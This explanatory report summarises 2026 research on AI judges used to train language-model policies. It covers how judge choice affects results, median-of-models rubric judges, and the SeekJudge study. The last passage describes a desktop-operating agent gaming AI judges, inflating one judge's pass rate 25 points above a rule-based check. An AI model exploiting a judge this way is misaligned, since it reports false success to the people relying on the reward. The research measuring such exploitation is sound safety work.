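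Plesner and colleagues trained small language models on medical, legal and financial questions with different AI judges, then had three leading models grade the results. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive judge, scored on average within about 1 point of those trained with the best judge. Judges that agreed more with the leading models didn't always train better policies, but a very weak judge left the smallest model well below its starting level. The Qwen3 8B policy also ended below its starting level when judged by an untrained copy of itself, even though that judge agreed fairly well with the leading models on fixed answers. The researchers don't know why. The only human grading was a check of 50 verdicts, so the researchers would not have noticed any bias that the judges shared with the graders.

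Some developers also train the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does so because medium-sized models often fail to follow a complicated rubric. For each criterion, it treats the median score of several leading models as correct, so errors that most of them share remain, as they do with an ensemble. The reward then depends on a learned model again, this time one fitted to AI labels.

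*SeekJudge* (2026) measures how far a policy can exploit AI judges. The researchers trained an agent to operate desktop software, and both an AI judge and a rule-based check marked every attempt. During training, CUAJudge's pass rate rose 25.0 percentage points more than the rule-based check's. The difference was 4.2 points for the paper's own judge and 2.9 points for OS-Themis. At the start of training, OS-Themis's pass rate was 16.9 points below the rule-based check's, so it was rejecting many successful attempts.
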